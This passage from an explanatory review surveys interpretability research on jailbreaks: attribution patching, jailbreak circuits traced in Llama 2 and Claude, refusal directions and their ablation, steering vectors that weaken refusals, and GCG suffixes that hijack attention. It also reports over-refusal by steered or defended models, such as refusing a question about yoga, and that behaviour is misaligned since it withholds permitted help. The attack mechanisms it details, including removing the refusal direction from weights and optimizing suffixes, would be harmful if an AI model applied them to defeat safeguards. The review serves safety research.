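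One fix is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations, as *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does. For the move from 1 to 5, the slopes at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying by the distance, 4, gives the true answer, 3. This takes more computation, since each point needs its own gradient.

Another repair adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use

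∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and that a bend in the patched component itself is a poor guide to it. The correction would not help with the move from 1 to 5, since f has no curvature at 1 either. It works when the function bends gradually.

### How good are the rankings?

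In token search, the gradient's ranking of candidates has little to do with their true ranking. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the two over 640 samples and found a concordance of 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement. This fits the weak link that Cardoso and colleagues found between rank and improvement within GCG's shortlist. But when they drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, those with better gradients did yield more improvements. The gradient therefore seems useful for choosing the shortlist but nearly useless for choosing among the tokens on it.

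Rankings of internal components are usually better, though they vary a lot. Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and true effects, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72.

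On one task, GPT-2 had to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important attention heads, which is good enough for many purposes. But it underestimated the effect of one head more than fourfold, ranking it 27th when its true effect was the seventh largest. The curvature correction moved this head up to 12th. On the same task in another small model, Pythia-410M, however, the patches were so large that a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Only splitting the change into smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

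Syed and colleagues found an even looser relationship in a small model that completes code documentation. The estimates explained 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. Their method was still better overall at recovering circuits (the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours) than an existing method that patches edges exactly. A rough ranking was enough to separate most of the important edges from the rest. The benchmark was also imperfect, since people had found the reference circuits by hand.

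*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that these errors often don't average out over many prompts. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. This makes the errors easier to correct. On a factual recall task, a correction based on exact measurements of some effects on a set of calibration prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

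Attribution patching may closely match activation patching in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two methods' results (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions.

Testing a shortlist exposes the candidates whose effect the gradient overestimates, but it can't recover those whose effect the gradient estimates as zero, as in the move from 1 to 5. An attacker can tolerate this because any suffix that works is enough. It is a more serious problem for someone trying to identify the components that produce a behaviour, because the missing ones may be among them.

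### A circuit for jailbreaks in Llama 2

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* applied attribution patching to its Llama 2 chat model. The researchers collected harmful requests with suffixes from an improved version of GCG and looked for the edges responsible for the start of a compliant answer. They used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 50 others to test it.

Attribution patching did not find a small circuit. A network with only the highest-scoring edges, fewer than 10% of the total, failed to reproduce the jailbroken answer. Subnetwork probing did better at similar sizes. It gives every edge an adjustable switch and uses gradient descent to turn off as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original. It takes more computation, but it evaluates edges together and doesn't depend on a single gradient taken at the start.

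For the causal check, the researchers removed the circuit by setting its edges, about 5% of the total, to zero. They generated only the first token this way, then let the intact model continue. The model refused 48% of jailbreak prompts about hacking and theft, and 80% of those from a broader set of harmful requests. The study's summary describes this as cutting attack success by up to 80%, but the baseline of replacing the first token with a random one already gave refusal rates of 28% and 30%. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the agreeable opening, which doesn't require removing the circuit.

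The remaining difference is substantial, particularly on the broader set, and suggests that the circuit helps to produce that opening. But 5% of the edges is still about 80,000 connections, and the researchers did not compare the result with removing the same number at random. They also didn't check whether the model could still do ordinary tasks without those connections. Whole answers generated without the circuit were nonsense, and many answers became repetitive even when it was removed for only one token. A word like "cannot" in such an answer is weak evidence that the model has recovered a normal refusal.

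### Tracing one jailbreak in Claude

Attribution graphs are meant to be more detailed. Their nodes are features, input tokens and output tokens, and their edges estimate how much one node directly contributed to another. Researchers make the nodes readable by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to compute an MLP's output from its input. Error nodes correct for the transcoders' errors on a given prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the result as a linearized local replacement model with frozen attention.

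Freezing attention means holding each head's attention pattern at what it was on that prompt. With this and the other simplifications, the direct effect of one feature on the next is linear, so the first-order estimate is exact inside the replacement model. The estimate is still inaccurate for the original model, because the replacement differs from the original and leaves out any effect that depends on attention changing.

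*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One case was a partly successful jailbreak whose prompt hid a weapon's name in the first letters of other words and included instructions to assemble the name and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the name, complied for about a sentence, and then refused.

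Researchers first traced how the model refused the jailbreak's request when it was stated plainly. Features for the weapon and for the word "make" together activated features for making that weapon, which activated features for dangerous requests and then for refusal. In the graph for the jailbreak prompt, separate pathways produced the letters of the weapon's name. The model didn't combine them into a representation of the weapon before writing the word, so nothing activated its refusal features at that stage.

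It was still unclear why the model didn't refuse as soon as it had written the word in its answer. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that attention had failed to connect the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they took a feature for making the weapon and activated it on that word, at ten times the level it reached later in the answer. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse immediately. For comparison, they activated features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts. Refusal never became the most likely outcome at any strength they tried, and its probability rose from almost nothing to at most 6%.

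This is good evidence, because the comparison shows that not every feature connected with the weapon has this effect. But tenfold activation is far outside the normal range, so the experiment shows what the feature can cause more clearly than what its absence caused in the original run. The graph could not explain why the refusal features stayed inactive, because it contains only active features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) addresses this gap by searching for safety features that are active when a model refuses and suppressed when a jailbreak succeeds, then checking whether switching them off turns refusals into compliance.

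The graph also missed part of the explanation for the late refusal. It linked the model's switch to refusing to features for the start of a new sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these features off, the model still refused in different words if attention was frozen, but went on complying if attention could respond to the change. The most important mechanism therefore seems to run through attention, which these graphs don't trace. The researchers also used the finding about sentences to make the jailbreak somewhat more effective, which at least shows that they had learned something real about it.

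This case may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. Even in these examples, they think they have found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### A statistical version, with weaker results

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for a general signature of successful jailbreaks. They used the same Llama 2 chat model as the circuit study, but with much smaller transcoders of 4,096 features per layer. They paired 30 harmless prompts with 30 attacks, only four of which succeeded. For each prompt and attack, they built a graph over the first six layers, then compared the graphs using four measures.

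One measure, path rerouting, correlated with success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). It measures how much the weights of the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph change under attack. The other three measures, including one for feature suppression, showed no significant correlation. Wagle and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by sending computation along other paths, not just by suppressing safety features.

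When they extended the graphs from six layers to 16, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attribute this to inaccurate transcoders in seven of the layers, but the two least accurate were already in the six-layer graphs that gave the original result. Those two capture only 21% and 44% of the variation in the activations they are supposed to reproduce. The rerouting scores for the same prompts in the two versions were essentially unrelated (r = −0.059), so it is hard to see how both could measure the same property of an attack.

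The causal check also failed. For each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three features that had increased the most, but the model did not return to refusing. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features, which is possible, since the three features made up only about 15% of the newly appearing activation. The graphs may also have identified the wrong features.

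Their test of the error nodes shows how little the transcoder features explained. With error nodes, the replacement's output was almost identical to the model's, with an average KL divergence of 0.0014. Without them, the divergence was 47, so the two gave completely different predictions. The low first figure shows only that the parts were added up correctly, because error nodes by definition contain whatever the features leave out.

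Part of the trouble is the choice of prompt pairs. Patching works best when two prompts differ in one respect, but a harmless question and an attack on another subject differ in many, so their graphs would differ even if the attack did nothing. *ADAG* (2026) makes a better comparison by tracing many variants of a single prompt, a jailbreak that gets harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Across the variants, the share of the output that the method attributed to one cluster of features rose with the refusal rate, while the share attributed to another rose with the attack's success rate. Steering the clusters changed the success rate in the directions expected from the attribution, though this was only one jailbreak on a small model.

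### Does a circuit found on one attack apply to others?

We can't tell from the circuit study, because all of its attacks were suffixes from the same kind of search. In Wagle and colleagues' sample, all four successes came from prompts that drift from a harmless subject to a harmful one, and the correlation with rerouting was strongest within that group. They also ran 500 further pairs on unrelated subjects, in which 42 attacks succeeded. The rerouting score was zero for every pair, because the two graphs had no paths in common.

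Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a variant of the Claude jailbreak that spelled out the weapon's name and did not work. The researchers had expected it to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak. But its graph had no features specifically for making the weapon, which suggested that the verb in the request didn't matter. When they changed the request from making the weapon to detecting it, the model still refused, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create one. The graph had led them to predict this surprising result correctly, but it didn't explain the refusal, because tracing the harmful-request features backwards led mostly to error nodes.

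*ASGuard* (2025) applied the version of attribution patching that averages gradients to three families of attack: changes of tense, GCG suffixes and requests rewritten in logical form. It produced a separate list of vulnerable attention heads for each family, and some heads were active only in the circuits for successful past-tense jailbreaks. Intervening on related heads outside these circuits had a negligible effect. This suggests that such circuits are at least partly specific to the attack.

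Other evidence points towards a shared mechanism. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) is a defence that learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken so that a model rejects harmful requests. Training on GCG attacks alone gave an average rejection rate of 97% across attack types, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98%. Training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, gave 96%, about the same as training on all three. The defence also refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive caution, so it may work across attack types partly because it makes the model more cautious in general.

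Different attacks may take different routes to the same part of the model, which would reconcile these results. A circuit traced from one attack would include that attack's route, while a defence could act on the shared part without anyone having traced the routes. Nobody has traced several kinds of attack through one model in enough detail to confirm this. However, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found some support for it in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They extracted a vector from the activations of one class of jailbreaks and made jailbreaks from other classes less effective by using it to change the model's activations directly.

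## How did steering a model's activations become a tool for both?

Ball and colleagues' experiment with a jailbreak vector used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or removing one, while the model runs. Unlike attribution, steering shows what the model does when an internal state is changed. It requires no special prompt or retraining, so it appeals both to people who want to control a model and to people who want to jailbreak one.

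Researchers first used steering to control model behavior. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trace the groundwork to studies from 2018 and 2022, and credit a 2023 paper on activation addition with the simple method of adding a vector to a model's activations. Wang and Shu soon used the same operation in an attack that got past refusals. Changing the vector's sign can be enough to switch from one use to the other. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that makes a model safer may make it less safe when applied in reverse.

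### Making and adding a vector

The usual way to make a steering vector is to take a difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the residual stream for each prompt at the same layer and position. If μ is the average activation for the harmful set and ν is the average for the harmless set, the steering vector is

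v = μ − ν.

Details that vary from prompt to prompt tend to average out, but any consistent difference between the two sets remains in v, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the harmful requests were mostly shorter, for example, v would partly represent length.

Contrastive activation addition, a popular version, reduces this problem by making the two sets as similar as possible. Each pair of prompts can be the same multiple-choice question with different answers, only one of which shows the trait the researcher wants to isolate.

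Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose μ = (4, 5) and ν = (1, 1). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector in the same direction.

Activation addition replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average harmless activation (1, 1) becomes (4, 5), the average harmful one. A negative α pushes the other way.

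### Removing a direction

Directional ablation removes whatever an activation contains along a direction and leaves the rest. For a unit vector r,

x′ = x − (r·x)r.

If x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product r·x is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the part of x along r is 3r = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from x gives x′ = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × (−2.4) = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0.

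Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while the amount ablation removes depends on each activation's component along r. Ablation also has side effects. In the example, it changed the second number from 0 to −2.4, which changes the input to any later part of the model that uses that number. A component of zero along r also isn't necessarily normal. The average harmless activation, (1, 1), has a component of 1.4, which ablation would remove as well.

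### The refusal direction

The best-known steering experiment grew out of an attempt to understand how a Llama 2 chat model refuses requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 128 harmful instructions from existing safety datasets with 128 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

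They took the difference in means at every layer and at each chat-template token after the user's message, which gave them many candidate vectors per model. They tested these on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the vector that best reduced refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They called its direction the refusal direction.

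They then tested the direction on requests they had not used to choose it. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers ablated the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector raised refusals on 100 harmless requests. A Gemma model that had listed the health benefits of yoga now refused to, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

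To count refusals, Arditi and colleagues looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A broken model might avoid those phrases while writing nonsense, so they also used a separate classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. In most of the models, removing the direction barely changed scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. But all the models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The larger Llama 3 model's score fell from 61.8 to 59.5. The researchers suggest that this test comes close to the subject of refusal because it includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes.

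The same experiment served as both interpretation and attack. To test whether refusal depends on this direction, Arditi and colleagues removed it and checked whether the model complied with harmful requests. They also made the removal permanent by editing the model's weights, which has the same effect as ablating the direction on every run.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of their results qualifies the claim that it is necessary. The Llama 2 models come with a default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt in place, most harmful requests still failed after the researchers removed the direction, so something else in those models could evidently prevent a harmful answer. The Qwen models have a minimal default prompt, and including it made little difference.

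The researchers call their work an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best. They also don't know what the direction represents. It may represent harm or danger, which then leads the model to refuse. The yoga answer fits that interpretation, although a model steered into refusing might generate a made-up reason afterwards.

### One direction or several?

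In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal by searching for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, rather than averaging activations. This resembles the way an attacker improves a suffix, but it avoids the problems of swapping tokens.

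Their loss trained the vector so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests, adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it would leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The vectors they found worked about as well as the difference in means when ablated and better, on average, when subtracted. They also reduced the drop in TruthfulQA accuracy by 40% on average.

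The same search can look for a whole region of directions. Wollschläger and colleagues chose several vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other and considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

This region is a cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), it is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The researchers optimized each cone so that every direction inside it would control refusal, then tested 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. However, the larger cones contained more directions that worked badly, and performance declined faster in small models than in large ones.

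A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five separate mechanisms. In one test, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction at a right angle to the original one. This still weakened the original direction in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions together. They therefore introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer.

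Several directions came close enough to this standard to count, and ablating any of them weakened refusals far more than ablating a random direction. Each new direction was generally weaker than the last. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, ablating several of them together weakened refusals more than ablating one, but ablating extra difference-in-means directions from other layers added nothing. This is reasonable evidence that the independent directions do different things. Wollschläger and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Pan and colleagues that found several refusal directions by another method.

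This evidence is limited because the researchers trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by steering the models with the original refusal direction. They were therefore searching for other ways to reproduce that direction's effects, and could have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

The original result mostly holds up. One direction is still enough to disrupt refusal in many models, and the search confirmed this with a direction found in a different way. But refusal has more than one such direction. The ablation results couldn't have ruled this out, because a process that needs several things at once fails when any one of them is missing. If a model has to recognize a request as dangerous and also decide to decline it, removing either step will stop the refusal.

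### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

The obvious defensive use of steering is to strengthen refusal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* tried this by amplifying SAE features linked to refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better, including difficult multi-turn ones, but its benchmark performance fell, even on safe inputs.

Developers also use steering for purposes unrelated to safety, such as making a model write in a particular style. Some of them regard it as a more precise and predictable alternative to fine-tuning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether such steering affects refusals. They gave 100 harmful requests to several open models, which refused all of them when unsteered. Adding a vector in a random direction raised the rate of harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. These figures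 exclude incoherent answers, which the grader counted as safe.

Steering with SAE features was about as harmful as steering with random directions. In one example, a feature for Portuguese made a Llama 3.1 model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also comply with a request it normally refused. Another of the most harmful features was labeled "brand identity". Someone reviewing a list of features for safety would have no reason to exclude either.

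Testing each feature in advance wouldn't help much, since a feature that stopped one refusal usually failed to stop others, and none worked on every request. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a developer would have to check every feature against an enormous and growing set of harmful requests. They also showed that someone with access to a steering interface could combine individual failures to refuse into a more general attack, without seeing the model's weights.

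Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when it does what the developer wanted. *Steering Externalities* (2026) used harmless data to make vectors for two practical purposes, making a model more compliant and making it format its output as JSON, a standard data format. Both substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The vectors made the words that usually open a refusal less likely, and moved the representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. The JSON result is perhaps more surprising, because formatting, unlike compliance, has no obvious connection with refusal. The JSON vector may also make the model more likely to begin its answer straight away, which would provide a connection.

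### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain this?

Perhaps these vectors point slightly against the refusal direction, so adding one partly subtracts refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this explanation on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then measured how well simple jailbreaks worked at different steering strengths.

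Some vectors raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points, while others lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

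The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor of the vector's effect on attack success. For one type of jailbreak, Li and colleagues found that it explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects in five of the six models, but they found no relationship in the smallest model. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. However, one vector that pointed along it also made models refuse many more harmless requests.

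To test whether the overlap caused these effects, Li and colleagues used the ablation formula to remove the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, then steered with what was left. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%.

These two results are hard to reconcile if only the refusal direction matters. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the vector may affect other refusal directions, like those in the cones, or that later layers may turn part of it back into a push along the removed direction. It is also possible that the overlap is mostly a marker of something else that vectors pointing against refusal share, such as a general push towards agreeing with the user, and that this shared feature causes most of the effect.

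*The Rogue Scalpel* disputes the overlap explanation more directly. Korznikov and colleagues compared their harmful SAE features with a known refusal direction and found cosine similarities close to zero. The same must be true of nearly all random vectors, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Hardly any of a random steering vector therefore points along or against the refusal direction.

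The two studies steered with different kinds of vector, and each could be right about its own kind. But a vector that has almost no overlap with the refusal direction may still affect it. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that, even when two directions are at right angles, changing one can weaken the other several layers later. Settling the question would require measuring how steering with a random vector affects the refusal direction throughout the model, separately for the requests it unlocks and those it doesn't.

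In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used gradient descent to learn which direction to remove from a steering vector, instead of assuming it was the known refusal direction. They looked for a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests without losing the vector's intended effect or making the model refuse more harmless requests.

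They tested vectors for three traits, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rates at the main steering strength were:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

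The correction also worked against three automated attacks, including GCG, that the researchers had not used to learn it. The corrected vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect on the larger Qwen model, and their effect increased slightly on the other two. False refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests but rose by up to about four percentage points on borderline ones compared with the original vectors.

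Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector's harm to safety is separable from its purpose. The practical result is impressive, but "separable" may be too strong. When they dropped both constraints in a test on the Llama model, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the intended effect reversed. The search therefore has to balance the three aims carefully, which suggests that the corresponding parts of the activation space are close together. The corrected vectors also made both Qwen models harder to attack than they were without steering. If the correction only removed a harmful component, attack success should return to its original level and go no lower.

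Li and Kasneci also tried removing more than one direction from a vector, though they tested this on only one vector. Removing two directions reduced attack success slightly more than removing one, but lost more than half of the vector's intended effect. Removing four or eight was no better than removing one. Refusal may have several dimensions, as the discovery of cones suggests, but a developer repairing a particular vector doesn't necessarily have to remove all of them.

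### What does a steering result prove?

Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe because it shows that changing an activation along some direction changes what the model does. It doesn't establish that the model normally produces the behaviour that way, because steering can put the model into states that no prompt would produce.

In the two-number example, adding v once takes the average harmless activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), a region that real harmful requests reach. Adding it three times gives (10, 13), far beyond the harmful average. Later layers never processed such an activation during training, so their response to it may be poor evidence of how they treat real ones. Even a single addition can produce an odd combination, such as a question about yoga with the danger level of a request for a weapon.

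Arditi and colleagues added their vector at its natural length, so the average shift stayed within the normal range along that direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* added vectors that were a large fraction of the length of a whole activation, mostly in directions with no known meaning. Its results show that refusal is easy to disturb, which matters to anyone who steers a deployed model, but they are much weaker evidence about how an ordinary jailbreak prompt works.

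Random vectors still provide a useful baseline. If steering with them can produce harmful answers in up to 13% of cases, a researcher who gets 10% by steering with a carefully chosen feature hasn't yet shown that the feature has anything to do with refusal. The researcher has to compare that result with random vectors of the same length in the same model and layer.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made a vector from the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Steering the original model with this vector made it give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. The rate of harmful answers rose with the steering strength at first and then fell. The model's text was becoming incoherent at the higher strengths, so the decline doesn't mean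 that the model had become safer.

A successful vector also does not have to work for the reason its name suggests. Azizi and colleagues used the curvature of a steering vector's effect to find a few "sharp" directions in which tiny changes have large and erratic effects. These made up only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. When the researchers steered with that part alone, the model's first word went against the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer, though the lowest figure is close to chance. Removing the sharp part from the full vectors improved longer answers in all 25 comparisons, so it does seem to have been making them worse. A vector for honesty can therefore contain a small part that makes some answers less honest, and an average over many prompts can hide this.

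To check whether a direction matters outside the laboratory, researchers can search for an input that changes it. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that would both make the model start a compliant answer and reduce the presence of one of their independent refusal directions in its activations. The suffixes they found greatly weakened the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text alone can therefore produce this weakened state, without direct intervention on the activations. The test can't show that weakening the direction caused the jailbreaks, because the search also rewarded compliance directly and a suffix changes many other things inside the model.

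## What have optimized attacks shown about how models refuse?

A suffix found by GCG is usually unreadable, so its text gives no clue to why it works. Researchers can more easily study its effect inside the model by running the same request with and without the suffix and comparing the activations that normally lead to a refusal.

### One suffix in one small model

After finding the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues made this comparison for a single suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, to control for the effect of appending any text. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at the last position before the answer. The similarity was high with no suffix and with the random suffix,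 but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

To find the attention heads involved, they then measured each head's direct contribution to refusal as the dot product of its output with the refusal direction. The eight heads that contributed most on plain harmful requests contributed much less when the adversarial suffix was present. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the suffix in place, much of their attention moved to the suffix.

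This suggests that the heads that normally trigger a refusal no longer attend to the part of the prompt that calls for one. But Arditi and colleagues did not test this explanation by forcing the attention back to the request. They call the analysis limited because it covers only one model and one suffix.

### Where a suffix acts

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Matan Ben-Tov, Mor Geva and Mahmood Sharif, examined the same idea on a much larger scale. They used GCG to optimize 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded the answers from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of at least 0.65 as successes and at most 0.35 as failures. They defined a suffix's universality as its success rate across all the instructions.

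Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, although the search had optimized each suffix on only one request. The suffixes also did more than produce the agreeable opening that GCG optimizes for. When the researchers supplied that opening themselves, adding a GCG suffix still produced more harmful answers than adding a meaningless one.

To find out where the suffixes act, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and used attention knockout to stop one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they did this to the chat-template tokens, which come between the user's message and the model's answer. Doing the same to the first words of the answer only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

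The basic result is less informative than it looks. Only the template tokens are between the suffix and the answer, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of them. If these tokens can't attend to the suffix, the model makes that prediction almost as if the suffix were absent, so we should expect it to start refusing.

To address this problem, the researchers chose the start of the answer themselves. When they made the model begin with filler, such as blank space, or with a word of agreement, the knockout still stopped nearly every jailbreak. Even when the answer began with a full agreeable opening, the knockout stopped more than 60% of jailbreaks for most suffixes. In these tests, the model could still access the suffix directly while generating the rest of the answer, but that was usually not enough for the jailbreak to succeed. These results are much better evidence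 that the template tokens matter.

They also ran the reverse test, using activation patching. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same instructions, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer worked slightly better. The copied outputs contain everything the template tokens had gathered, from the request as well as the suffix, so patching alone can't show that the suffix supplied the crucial part. Together with the knockouts, though, it is good evidence that a GCG suffix has most of its effect before the model starts writing.

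### The dominance score

To measure how much the template tokens take from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up the attention output at the last template token. In any layer, this output is a vector y, the sum of contributions from all the positions that the heads read. The contribution yᵢ from position i is the information the heads take from that position, scaled by how much attention they pay to it. For a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the dominance score is

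D(T) = (y_T · y) / (y · y),

where y_T is the sum of yᵢ over the tokens in T. The score is the share of the total output that comes from T, counting only what points in the same direction as the total. If we divide the whole prompt into groups, their scores add up to 1.

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), so the total is y = (4, 0). The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, and the rest of the prompt gets 0.25. The second numbers cancel, so they add nothing to either score.

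The researchers compared GCG suffixes with several other kinds of added text, including random characters, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of the GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other text. Successful attacks also greatly reduced the request's own score. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. The researchers call this effect hijacking.

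The model can answer a request that has so little influence on the template tokens presumably because it attends to the request directly as it writes the answer. The request comes before the suffix, so the suffix can't change what the model computes at the request's positions, only what later positions take from them. On this account, the model has all the information it needs to answer, but very little of it reaches the template tokens, where the model would normally begin a refusal.

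### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Hijacking also helps explain universality. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance score of each of 350 suffixes over a set of harmful instructions, and compared this average, layer by layer, with the suffix's universality. The correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21 and absent in the first and last layers. In layer 20, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62).

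They chose the layer using 10 instructions and got similar values on 20 others, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best layer after the fact. The relationship also held when they measured dominance on a single instruction, and when they included only attacks that had ended in a refusal. The last check rules out the possibility that dominance is simply higher whenever an attack succeeds.

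A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality rankings. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, so drawing attention away from the request seems necessary for high universality. However, some attacks failed despite high dominance.

The researchers then tested the explanation by increasing hijacking and by suppressing it. When they added a reward for hijacking to the search, the suffixes became more universal in all three models tested. To suppress hijacking, they took the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. On a set of GCG prompts that had originally succeeded 60% of the time, this lowered the success rate to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by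 about two percentage points or less.

Both results support the claim that hijacking helps cause the jailbreaks. The damping result is particularly convincing because the method doesn't use information about which tokens belong to the suffix. However, between 9% and 24% of the attacks still worked, either because the damping was incomplete or because the suffixes also cause jailbreaks in another way.

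### Attack objectives as hypotheses

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, changed the goal of the search rather than analysing finished suffixes. Their version of GCG ignores the words of the answer and looks for a suffix that makes activations lie as little as possible along the refusal direction. The search can do this at one place in the model or at many. They treat each choice as a hypothesis about where the model encodes refusal, and the success of the resulting attack as evidence for it.

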